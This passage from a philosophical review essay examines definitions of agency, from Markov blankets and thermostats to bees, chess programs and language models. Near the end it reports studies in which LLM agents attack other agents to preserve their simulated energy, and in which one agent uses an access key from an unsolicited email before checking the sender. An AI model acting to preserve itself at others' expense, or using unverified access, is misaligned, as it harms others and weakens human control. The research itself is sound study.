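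In 2021 Raja and colleagues described a "Markov blanket trick". If a theorist can impose a blanket on a system after the fact, they can redescribe almost any behaviour as inference, which makes it hard to see what could prove the theory wrong. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets, if we count "soft" blankets that are not completely sealed. It suggests that candle flames might have such blankets too. This may save the free energy principle, but if both flames and bacteria have blankets, having one cannot distinguish an agent from a flame. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) similarly attributes many of the objections to an earlier focus on static blankets.

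Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the condition on a simulated chemical system. Two substances react and diffuse across a surface, and one of them forms spots that grow, divide, compete for the other substance and die. Pearson measured the concentration inside each spot and in a ring just outside it. His candidate for the blanket was the net flow of the two substances across the spot's edge. If the flow were a blanket, then among spots with the same flow, knowing the concentration inside would not help predict the concentration outside.

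The inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) before Pearson took the flow into account and 0.130 afterwards. The shared information rose because the flow depends on the difference between the two concentrations, and once you know the difference, learning one concentration tells you more about the other. When he used the concentration at the edge as the blanket instead, the shared information fell, but only to 0.061 nats.

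The visible edge of a spot fails the test, but this doesn't prove that the spots have no blanket, since Pearson tested only particular boundaries and reduced each region to an average. He also found that a band of the surrounding field, about as wide as a spot's radius, screens the inside of the spot from the field beyond the band. But he points out that any field with short-range interactions would behave like this, so the band is not evidence that a spot infers anything.

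Pearson also cites Aguilera and colleagues, who showed that even in simple linear systems, blankets do not generally arise, because they need particular patterns of sparse connection. A physical barrier may not be enough to form a blanket. In a hut, for example, the weather affects the air inside only through the walls, but the air also depends on how warm the walls were an hour ago. If you know only the walls' present temperature, the present weather may still be a clue to their earlier temperature, and so to the air inside.

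### The thermostat and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such measure could settle whether a system is an agent. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They start from the 2009 conditions, treating the norm condition as two separate requirements, a goal and adaptivity. They argue that a thermostat meets or fails each requirement only relative to a choice, and that nothing about the thermostat settles the choice:

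1. An agent needs a boundary. One could draw it around the device on the wall, or include the heater, or include the householder who sets the dial. In the last case, the target temperature comes from inside the system.
2. An agent has to be the source of its action. Whether it is depends on which variables a causal model includes. In a model with only the room's temperature and the heater, the thermostat seems to decide when the heater runs. In a model that includes the dial and the metal strip that bends as it warms, the switching may look like one more link in a chain that began elsewhere.
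3. An agent needs a goal. But a broken thermostat that always gives the output "20°" could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these as meaningless, one needs a further principle, for instance that a goal must be useful for prediction.
4. An agent has to adapt. The thermostat's output changes when the room cools, which counts as adapting if any change in output does. But it always responds to a given temperature in the same way, so on a stricter standard it follows one fixed rule and never adapts.
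5. A frame is a set of choices on these four matters. Since being an agent consists of meeting all four requirements, whether the thermostat is an agent depends on the frame.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, and say that they have not rigorously defined a frame or given a formal proof. They also say it is unclear how to choose a frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that, on this view, agency is a property of a perspective and cannot be an objective feature of a system. That follows from the view, and Abel and colleagues would accept much of it. A stronger objection to their argument would have to show that one of the choices is not arbitrary.

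The third premise is the most vulnerable. It relies on the fact that behaviour alone never reveals a unique goal. For example, if every outcome were worth zero to a system, any action would be as good as any other, so that goal fits all behaviour. But theorists of self-maintenance don't infer a norm from behaviour alone, because they also ask what would happen to the system if conditions changed. Abel and colleagues limit the point about behaviour to cases without intervention, and scrambling is an intervention. A thermostat cut off from the room's temperature lasts just as long, whereas a forager cut off from its sensor is much more likely to die. This difference between the two systems doesn't depend on the goals an observer assigns them.

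The fourth premise is weaker for a similar reason. Under Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, a change counts only if it slows or reverses a drift towards the limits of viability. Somebody still has to define viability, but that is one choice instead of two.

The argument is stronger about boundaries and sources of action. Closure of constraints gives a principled boundary, but only relative to the best available description of what depends on what. Barandiaran and colleagues conceded that a modeller has some freedom to choose what to treat as a variable, and this choice affects whether the system counts as the source of its action.

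Still, a result can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but everyone agrees on whether two cars collided. Similarly, some verdicts about agency may hold across every reasonable frame, even if no definition works without one. A rock scores close to zero over a day or a year, with or without the soil around it. A hurricane's score changes with the range of seas in the comparison, so the verdict on it is less secure. Agreement across reasonable frames is a weaker standard than the ideal in *Defining Agency*, partly because people can disagree about which frames are reasonable.

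Kolchinsky and Wolpert had already suggested searching for the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the highest score. They call a system an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. This would make agency a matter of degree and might let a computer find agents automatically. But they leave open which of their measures to maximise, and maximising the score would favour the comparison with cold seas, which makes a hurricane look more like an agent. For an artefact of unknown origin, it would be safer to try many frames and report how the score varies. If the artefact scores well only under one unusual choice of boundary, the score depends more on that choice than on the artefact.

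## Agents that do not maintain themselves

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting sticks in the skin, and pulling away tears open her abdomen and kills her. Stinging still seems to be something she does, and she can fail at it, for example by getting tangled in fur. So either an agent need not maintain itself, or the self-maintenance requirement has to allow for acts that kill the agent.

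Read literally, the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues excludes the bee's sting. It makes agency relative to a particular coupling with the environment, and the changes an agent makes to that coupling must help maintain the agent. The bee is therefore an agent when she gathers nectar but not when she stings, so the definition classes the sting with a Parkinson's tremor. Requiring only that this kind of act usually benefit the agent would still exclude the sting, because stinging a mammal practically always kills the bee.

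### The bee and the hunger striker

One reply is that the colony is the real agent. Workers build the comb, warm the brood and feed the queen, and the colony outlives any of them, so a fatal sting can help maintain it. But then the bee is something like a white blood cell, though she seemed a clear example of an agent in her own right. The reply also conflicts with closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio argue that a band of hunters and cooks lacks strict closure, partly because each person is already a closed system, and the same seems true of bees.

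Another reply appeals to the lineage. Bees that defended their hives left more surviving relatives, so natural selection favoured stinging. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) understand an organism's goals as outcomes that increase its own reproduction or that of its relatives. They mention *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. Selection explains the behaviour of both the marsupial and the bee, but the standard for judging that behaviour is now reproductive success in past generations. The first cell would have no norms under this standard because it had no ancestors, whereas the argument from viability gave it norms because of how it was organised at the time.

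The best reply is to require that the system maintain itself, but not that every action help it do so. The bee has kept herself alive for weeks, and stinging is something such a system can do. Self-maintenance can then still be necessary for agency, but it no longer explains why a sting that misses is a failure. The theory was attractive largely because it seemed to explain where an agent's standards come from.

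A prisoner on hunger strike is a harder case, because she knows that refusing food may kill her but refuses it for weeks. Theorists of self-maintenance can say that her norms belong to a way of life rather than to her metabolism. Her convictions, friendships and habits of protest support one another, and giving in would break that pattern.

But her death would also break up her way of life, so the fatal hunger strike still fails if the standard is that this way of life should continue. One could answer that other people in the movement will carry on, but then the movement is the agent, as the colony was in the bee's case. Or one could say that she succeeds by staying true to her commitments, whether or not they continue. This is the most plausible description of her, but the standard no longer comes from viability. People in some movements, such as campaigns to eradicate a disease, are even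 trying to make their movement unnecessary.

Testing a minimal definition on people might be a mistake. *Why people are atypical agents* argues that philosophers should take insects as the standard case and count people as agents only by extension, as they do countries and corporations. This view might justify setting aside the hunger striker, but it would make the bee a more important counterexample.

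### The chess program and the robot that takes itself apart

A chess program does nothing to keep itself in existence. Its owner supplies the electricity, and losing a game doesn't harm it. Yet it will give up its queen to force checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one attack, it searches for another.

The usual reply is that the program is a tool with borrowed goals. Soto and Sonnenschein write that the agency machines appear to express reflects the humans who created them. This is reasonable as a view about responsibility, since nobody would blame the program if its owner used it to cheat in a tournament. But the programmers didn't choose its moves, and couldn't have if it plays better than they do. The origin of a goal also doesn't settle whose goal it is now. Natural selection gave the bee her tendency to sting, and a soldier may come to fight wholeheartedly for an aim that somebody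 else chose.

A defender of the definition could say that a goal is a system's own if the system's existence depends on reaching it. The chess program's goal fails this test, but so do the goals of the bee that stings and the prisoner on hunger strike.

A hypothetical robot has the task of stopping leaks in a dam. It recharges itself, replaces its worn joints and avoids falling rocks, because it can't mend anything if it is broken. When it runs out of patches with one hole left, it cuts plates from its own body to seal the hole and never works again.

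The reply about borrowed goals applies here too. López-Díaz and Gershenson also hold that a system that learns fast by destroying its own viability should not count as intelligent in the biological sense. But suppose engineers gave the robot a new body that built and replaced all its own parts, as a cell does, without changing how it chooses actions. It would then maintain itself but still take itself apart for the dam. If the new body makes it an agent, its agency has nothing to do with the goal it acts on. If it was already an agent, self-maintenance is not necessary for agency. Someone committed to the theory can accept the first option, but the theory then explains little about why agents do what they do.

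### Two kinds of self-preservation

Constitutive self-maintenance is the activity that keeps a system in existence and, on the theories discussed here, makes it an agent. A bacterium does this when it replaces its proteins. Instrumental self-preservation is what an agent does to survive because survival helps it reach some other goal, as when the robot recharges itself for the sake of the dam.

An agent can maintain itself by making its own parts without preserving itself for the sake of a further goal, and the reverse is also possible. The bacterium maintains itself but has no further goal that its survival serves, while the original robot preserves itself but doesn't make its own parts. Most people do both, since their cells replace their own proteins and they look before crossing a road because they have plans to carry out. The chess program does neither. It protects its king, but it does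 nothing to keep the computer switched on.

One way to tell them apart is to change the situation so that survival no longer helps with the goal. If another machine took over the dam, a robot that cared only about the dam would have no reason to go on recharging, whereas a bacterium would keep replacing its proteins.

Confusing the two can lead to mistakes in both directions. A machine that protects itself may still fail the self-maintenance test, and a machine that fails the test may still resist being switched off. Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, quotes a passage by Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett in which agents use information to perform tasks, "beginning with the fundamental task of self-preservation". The phrase fits either kind. (Survival helps with many different goals, which is why it matters later for predicting unfamiliar agents.)

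### Definitions that drop the requirement

The simplest alternative to self-maintenance is to require that an agent have a goal, without limiting what the goal is. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a working definition on which any goal is valid for any agent, and acknowledges that this definition is very weak. A stone could then have the goal of lying still, so a definition that drops self-maintenance needs another way to rule out the stone.

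Dennett asked whether treating something as an agent helps to predict it. In the intentional stance, an observer assumes that a system has certain beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Nobody can follow all the voltages in a computer well enough to predict its next chess move, but a good player who assumes that the program wants to win will often guess it. Assuming that a stone wants to lie still doesn't help, because physics already predicts its behavior easily.

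This seems to make agency depend on the observer's limitations. A being that could calculate every voltage would not need to mention goals. Dennett thought such a being would still miss a real pattern, because very different arrangements of voltages lead to the same good move. That is a fair answer for the chess program, but borderline cases still require judgement.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contrast into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to work out which description is more probable, given the behaviour:

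P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

They illustrate the method with an object moving around a simple grid, but a different example makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose an object passes ten junctions, each with four exits, and takes the only shortest route to one of 1,000 rooms. If it is a device following an unknown rule that fixes an exit at each junction, the probability of this route is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it is an agent taking the shortest route to its goal, and each of the 1,000 rooms was equally likely to be that goal, the probability is one in a thousand. The behaviour is therefore about 1,000 times more probable if the object is an agent.

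The final answer also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who thought devices were 1,000 times more common than agents would now consider the two about equally likely. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. A harder problem is that the method uses only behaviour. A machine that replayed a recording of the object's route would get the same score, although it would follow that route even if somebody moved the room.

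Kenton, Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in *Discovering Agents* (2022) by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), they explain the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and steps left or right. There may be cheese at either end, and the floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips the wrong way.

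1. The experimenter identifies three variables: the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether it gets the cheese.
2. Each variable has a "mechanism" that governs it. These are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and how likely the cheese is to be at each end.
3. The experimenter changes one mechanism while keeping the others fixed. If the ice now usually carries the mouse the opposite way, the mouse learns to step away from the cheese. If the cheese is usually at the other end, it changes direction too.
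4. The experimenter then breaks the link between position and cheese, so that where the mouse ends up makes no difference to what it gets. It no longer adjusts to the ice.

The fourth step shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so the algorithm labels getting it as the mouse's "utility", meaning what it is trying to achieve. It labels the step left or right as the mouse's decision. The same kind of experiment would work on the dam robot. If the dam stayed dry whether or not the robot was working, and the robot still recharged itself, it would not be preserving itself only for the sake of the dam.

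### What the rival definitions say about the test cases

The table gives informal answers for the seven test cases and the four counterexamples. The Khepera in the table avoids walls by a fixed rule.

| System | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Agent or device? | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | Device | No |
| Thermostat | Hardly | Device | No, though its maker might redesign it |
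| *E. coli* swimming | Somewhat | Could be either | Doubtful for one cell, likely over generations |
| Khepera robot | A little | Device | No |
| Business firm | Yes | Agent | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Agent | Often, if it can see the new effects |
| Artefact of unknown origin | Depends on its behaviour | Depends on its behaviour | Only an experiment could show this |
| Honeybee stinging | Yes | Could be either | Doubtful for one bee, likely over generations |
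| Hunger striker | Yes | Agent | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Agent | Only if it gets the new rules or further training |
| Dam robot | Yes | Agent | Yes, as described |

All three tests exclude the flame without mentioning metabolism, and none excludes the hunger striker or the dam robot for destroying itself. The bacterium, which is the best example for theorists of self-maintenance, is harder to classify. If the sugar in a pond began to come with a poison that *E. coli* could not detect, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards the sugar, though selection might change this rule over many generations. The result of the third test therefore depends on how long the experimenter waits and on whether the system includes the process that produced it. The same difficulty arises with the thermostat and its maker.

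*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the third test on similar grounds. It points out that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also criticises the algorithm as impractical, because it is theoretical and nobody can simply run it on a real system. These problems are serious for anyone testing an unfamiliar object, because they have to choose suitable variables before the test can begin.

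The rival definitions are better at identifying systems that behave as if they had goals, but they don't explain why reaching a goal should be a success for the system itself, which self-maintenance was meant to explain. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook avoids choosing between definitions by scoring systems on eight dimensions of agency. A program that recommends videos scores highly on goal-directedness, because its training tailors everything it does to one objective, such as the time people spend watching. It scores very poorly on embodiment, partly because it doesn't maintain the physical conditions for its own existence. Crook argues that this combination can harm people, since they may not notice that they are dealing with something whose goals conflict with theirs. A profile is more informative than a single verdict on whether the program is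 an agent, but it doesn't settle which of the dimensions, if any, is necessary for agency.

### Whether agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biologists need the concept at all. They mainly criticise the view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Their argument has three parts:

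1. **Goals.** Where an organism's behaviour seems directed at a goal, either it is an adaptation, which natural selection explains, or the organism mentally represents the goal, which only some animals can do. Nothing is left over that yeast, ferns and mammals share.
2. **Context.** Organisms respond differently in different circumstances, but biologists can explain this by including more of the circumstances in the mechanism. For example, what a stem cell turns into depends partly on signals from the surrounding tissue.
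3. **Self-determination.** Nobody can test the claim that a whole organism, and not some part of it, causes a process, because an experimenter cannot disturb the whole without disturbing its parts.

When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, *E. coli* switches on a group of genes for digesting lactose. Two regulatory proteins detect the sugars and control the switch. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that calling this a choice adds nothing to the account of the proteins and how they evolved. They also note that heated fluids can switch between patterns of convection, which nobody calls a decision.

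They make a much weaker objection to theories that define agency by how a cell maintains itself. Those theories describe the cell's organisation in terms that don't presuppose agency, so the objection is only that they could do without the word "agency". Still, a minimal definition that nobody needs would be a poor result. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda makes explanatory indispensability one of two requirements for a scientific account of agency.

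Ball replies that the critics have made a category error, because agency is something to explain, not a rival explanation. Biologists still need the concept of photosynthesis, even though it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. Natural selection may explain why hares flee from foxes in general, but not when a particular hare will change direction. This is a good reply to the charge that agency must compete with mechanism. But if agency is something to explain, calling the hare an agent doesn't explain the turn either. A critic might respond that agency is then "just a gloss on something that science has always known", a phrase quoted in Quanta Magazine.

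A more modest defence is that goal-based explanations save effort. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that such explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, need less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works. They also risk leaving things out. This defence supports the intentional stance more than it supports self-maintenance, because an explanation can be convenient whatever the organism is made of and however it keeps itself going.

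López-Díaz and Gershenson answer the charge directly. They agree that agency is no extra force and that mechanisms remain necessary. What the concept adds, in their view, is a condition on how the mechanisms are organised. An agent itself produces and maintains the equipment with which it measures its surroundings and controls its responses, and it can revise which variables it responds to. An ordinary account of a mechanism takes the parts as given, whereas theirs also asks what keeps producing them. They propose to test this in six steps:

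1. Specify the behaviour to explain, the timescale and the supposed boundary of the system.
2. Separate the lasting structures from the faster processes they channel.
3. Map which of these produce, repair or modify which others, and mark anything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each structure and check whether the behaviour changes as the map predicts, while controlling for general damage.
5. Interrupt a structure and see whether the system restores or replaces it without help.
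6. Repeat the test with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

This would show whether the system maintains itself, but they require more than that for agency. The system also has to act on an internal organisation that anticipates future conditions. To test for this, an investigator first predicts how well the system will survive from its present surroundings and reactions alone, and then adds the internal variables that supposedly do the anticipating. If the errors in the two predictions are *L*₀ and *L*₁, the improvement is

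G_pred = *L*₀ − *L*₁

The investigator then disrupts those internal variables and measures how much less able the system is to act in ways that preserve it. Both results must be positive, because a variable might predict survival without affecting it, and disrupting a simple feedback system could reduce survival even though the system doesn't anticipate anything. The clock in the bacterium *Synechococcus*, which switches genes on and off with the time of day, would be a natural test case. The bacterium would pass if including the clock's state improved on a prediction made from the present light alone, and if disabling the clock did more harm than equally severe damage elsewhere.

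López-Díaz and Gershenson also apply their conditions to synthetic vesicles, small chemical compartments that grow and multiply without being alive. They expect low scores, because the vesicles reproduce without making equipment for measurement and control. The framework can therefore distinguish agency from reproduction, and experiments could prove its classifications wrong.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can test for agency. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the concept is unnecessary, because DiFrisco and Gawne could accept every measurement and say the results describe only an unusually complicated mechanism. To refute them, biologists would need to find that systems that pass these tests share some further property that biologists could not have predicted from each mechanism separately. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme preliminary and say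 that no single measure in it is sufficient evidence of agency.

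## Whether machines can meet the self-maintenance test

No existing computer program makes the hardware it runs on, so today's machines fail the strictest tests of self-maintenance. This may only reflect the present state of engineering, or something about algorithms may rule self-maintenance out. It is also unclear whether a looser kind of self-maintenance would be enough for agency, such as a program that pays its own running costs.

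Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that the gap is fundamental and rests on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- **Autopoiesis.** Organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them the goal of staying alive. An algorithm gets its target from someone else.
- **Embodiment.** Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such division. Enzymes read its genes, the genes specify those enzymes, and the enzymes fold correctly only in a carefully regulated fluid that the whole cell maintains.
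- **Large worlds.** In a "small world", every problem comes already defined, with a known set of possible solutions. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger holds that algorithms exist only in small worlds.

He concludes that no algorithm will become an agent by getting bigger. He expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

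The third difference is the least convincing. Jaeger says that algorithms cannot use common sense or handle ambiguity. But *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which also denies that language models are agents, reports that such models have passed several tests designed to require common sense. Jaeger could reply that a model still handles only strings of symbols in a fixed format. However, a bacterium's input is also limited to the chemicals that its receptors detect, and a problem presented in a fixed format can still be poorly defined, as when a model is given a vague letter to interpret.

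The second difference is real, but it may come from comparing the wrong things. A genome on its own can't maintain anything either. If a factory's software directed robots that replaced the factory's chips, motors and power lines, the factory as a whole might have closure of constraints, even though the software alone did not. Jaeger accepts that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to overcome the limitation. He thinks this would take a new kind of computer architecture and far more adaptable materials. He doubts that anyone will have them soon, which is reasonable but doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

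On autopoiesis, Jaeger concedes that a computer can simulate a self-producing network. He cites mathematical arguments that any such simulation must be incomplete, but does not present them. Most of his case therefore depends on what he says about goals.

### Goals that come from outside

The argument about goals needs four steps:

1. An agent must have goals of its own.
2. Every algorithm gets its goals from people, who either write them down or choose the training data and the training procedure.
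3. A goal that came from somebody else is not the system's own.
4. So no algorithm is an agent.

The second step is roughly true, although training can also produce tendencies that nobody chose. The third step matters most, and the soldier who adopts somebody else's cause already counts against it. A synthetic bacterium is better evidence. Suppose chemists decide to make a bacterium that lives on sugar, and assemble it from bottled ingredients to match a natural one molecule for molecule. Without sugar it starves, as the natural one would. If the natural bacterium's need for sugar is its own, it is hard to see why the synthetic one's is not. Jaeger has a reason to agree, since he expects any truly general artificial intelligence to come from a laboratory and counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence.

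So the fact that somebody designed the goal can't matter by itself. A defender could instead ask whether the system's existence depends on reaching the goal, but that test doesn't mention the designer. Under that test, Jaeger's first difference also becomes a claim about how people build programs today. That claim supports his prediction that a language model will never set its own goals only if nobody could ever build one into a self-maintaining system.

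Giving a program a robot body might not make it an agent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that engineered systems may have to learn through contact with the physical world to become agents, but acknowledges that such contact may not give them an objective of their own. A delivery robot that learns to climb stairs, for example, still has the goal people gave it, which is to deliver parcels.

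### Language models and the 2009 conditions

Barandiaran helped write the 2009 definition, and in *Transforming Agency* he and Almendros apply its three conditions to language models. In their view, the models fail two conditions and partly fail the third. They accept, though, that people who equate the mind with information processing will find it hard to deny that these models are agents.

They first ask whether the model is an individual, and find it difficult to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which could run other programs equally well. None of these produces itself. After training, the model's output also leaves no trace in the model, apart from the text that it reads back. This is correct about a model on its own, but engineers now give models memory files that the models can rewrite, so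 the individual might be the model together with its memory files.

On the norm condition, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that nothing is at stake for the model. It doesn't run down if it performs badly, and its developers supplied the error measure used in training. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never does so unprompted. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without external signals.

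The point about unprompted mistakes is weaker now because, as Barandiaran and Almendros note, developers often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A model that corrects its own algebra still uses a standard it got from training, so the objection about where the standard came from still applies. But that objection depends on the doubtful third step of the argument about goals.

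The remaining condition is that the system be a source of its interaction with the world. A bare model only responds to prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. But the model's output becomes part of its next input, and with tools and plans it can change what it will respond to later. They therefore conclude that it fails this condition only partly.

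They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that holds conversations and carries out tasks without purposes of its own. Its output often looks purposeful because it learned from text people wrote for their own purposes.

This verdict does not depend on metabolism, because Barandiaran and Almendros allow a self-sustaining web of habits to give an agent its norms. Other theorists hold a stricter, "strong" view that ties autonomy to metabolism. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts this view with "soft" accounts, which accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance. If the soft accounts are right, a machine could pass the test, but we would have to examine particular machines to find out whether any does.

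### A spectrum from stones to people

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, take an intermediate view that distinguishes systems by where their constraints come from. They consider a system an agent if and only if it compresses many small-scale details into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain the details, and it generates those constraints itself.

A rise in temperature often comes before a shortage of oxygen, for example, and *E. coli* responds to the warmth by turning down its respiration genes in advance. One variable represents many molecular events and then changes what the molecules do.

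Horibe and Suzuki apply the conditions to cases ranging from a rolling stone, which has no such loop, to humans. The governor on a steam engine controls a valve but doesn't compress any information. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to summarise data, compresses information but doesn't use the summary to constrain itself. Language models do both, but an external objective shaped their organisation, so Horibe and Suzuki call it "structural". They call a bacterium's organisation "teleological" because its constraints arise from its own regulation, and they count the bacterium as a minimal agent.

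This is more informative than a yes or no, since it shows what a language model has that a stone lacks. But the model still fails the second condition, as the stone does. The evidence that bacteria generate their own constraints is also open to question. When experimenters reversed the usual link between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken their response. Similarly, the visual system of a line of fruit flies regressed over 1,400 generations in the dark. In both cases, evolution over generations changed the constraints. If that counts as the organisms' own doing, we need a reason why changes made in training don't count as the model's.

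Horibe and Suzuki could point out that trainers, unlike natural selection, have a target in mind, but so did the chemists who made the synthetic bacterium. Horibe and Suzuki are more persuasive when they recommend that engineers build systems that must maintain their own organisation to continue existing.

### Scarcity in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how language models behave when told that they could die. They put agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid, where each agent could see a 5-by-5 area around itself. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1 and producing offspring used 150, while a piece of food supplied 50. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that they would die if their energy ran out, and that they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs, but didn't tell them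 to survive.

In one experiment, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In some trials the prompt also said that the agent was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, the agent had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in some trials, and in others it crossed poison that the prompt said would soon kill any agent that stepped on it. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked and the share in which they followed the treasure instruction.

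| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Complied, safe route | Complied, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
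| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, at 83.3%. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83.3% of them. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had six trials, and GPT-4o probably attacked in five.

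Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed habits of survival from human writing. They also think GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine instinct, because it mostly disappeared when the prompt mentioned a game. But this result is at least as good evidence that the model was continuing whatever kind of story the prompt set up. A bacterium's need for sugar, by comparison, does not depend on how its situation is described.

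The treasure experiment is also ambiguous. The three models that always complied advanced 6.7 squares on average when there was poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to step on the poison either.

In a separate experiment with plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Most did so when they had barely more than the 150 units it required, which left them close to death. This would be strange if they were acting on a survival instinct, but it makes sense if the model was imitating living things in general. The simulated deaths did not affect the models themselves.

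### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six language-model agents that operate on the internet and spend real money. It covers about the first twelve weeks after the agents were started in spring 2026. The model in each agent begins every session without memories of its own. Other programs start it on a schedule, store its memories and give it text files that describe who it is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files, and so influence its next session. Each call to the model reduces a budget, and the researchers treat running out of money as death.

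The project was built on software that came with instructions telling the agent it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabeled "Assistant" and "User" as "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read.

Early on, one of the agents woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next session. It later wrote essays and a small game. Another agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. A third, liv, accepted an access key for an online service from an unsolicited email and used it before checking who had sent it. The agents then began recording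 how much they trusted each contact. They also signed one another's memory records as evidence that an agent had been running continuously and was not just a person typing prompts.

The agents were much less successful at earning a living. The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep itself going. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned by itself came on day 85, when a stranger bought sami's collection of 20 essays for $5, a third of a day's allowance.

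Masumori and colleagues also studied how the agents' behaviour changed by analysing about 10,500 messages on Discord, a chat service. They called a message spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. The share of spontaneous messages rose steeply after the April changes. It also became easier to tell which agent had written a spontaneous message, though the agents remained almost indistinguishable in conversation. The agents ran on several models, which might explain some of the differences between them but not why those differences grew.

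This was a proof of concept with no control condition, and the researchers were closely involved. They opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and added new tools and processes throughout, often because an agent had asked. The agents could find out that they were part of an artificial life project, and the subject sometimes came up, so some of what they wrote about survival may just reflect that. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge all this. They don't claim the agents are alive, and they say they can't cleanly separate what emerged from what the new prompt produced.

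### Whether a budget can supply a norm

*The Agent Economy* (2026) claims that agents able to pay for their own computing would be "genuinely autonomous agents capable of self-maintenance". Masumori and colleagues are more cautious, but they too say the budget makes persistence "normative", meaning that it can go well or badly for the agent. The designers wrote the budget rule, but the synthetic bacterium suggests this doesn't disqualify it. It matters more whether the agent really depends on obeying the rule.

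In one respect it does, because computing costs money and the agent stops if nobody pays. People also depend on rules that others wrote. A tenant who doesn't pay her rent may lose her home, and paying it is still her own concern. But she also needs shelter, a need that no landlord created and that she would still have if rent were abolished. Sami would lack nothing if the researchers dropped the budget rule and paid the bills themselves.

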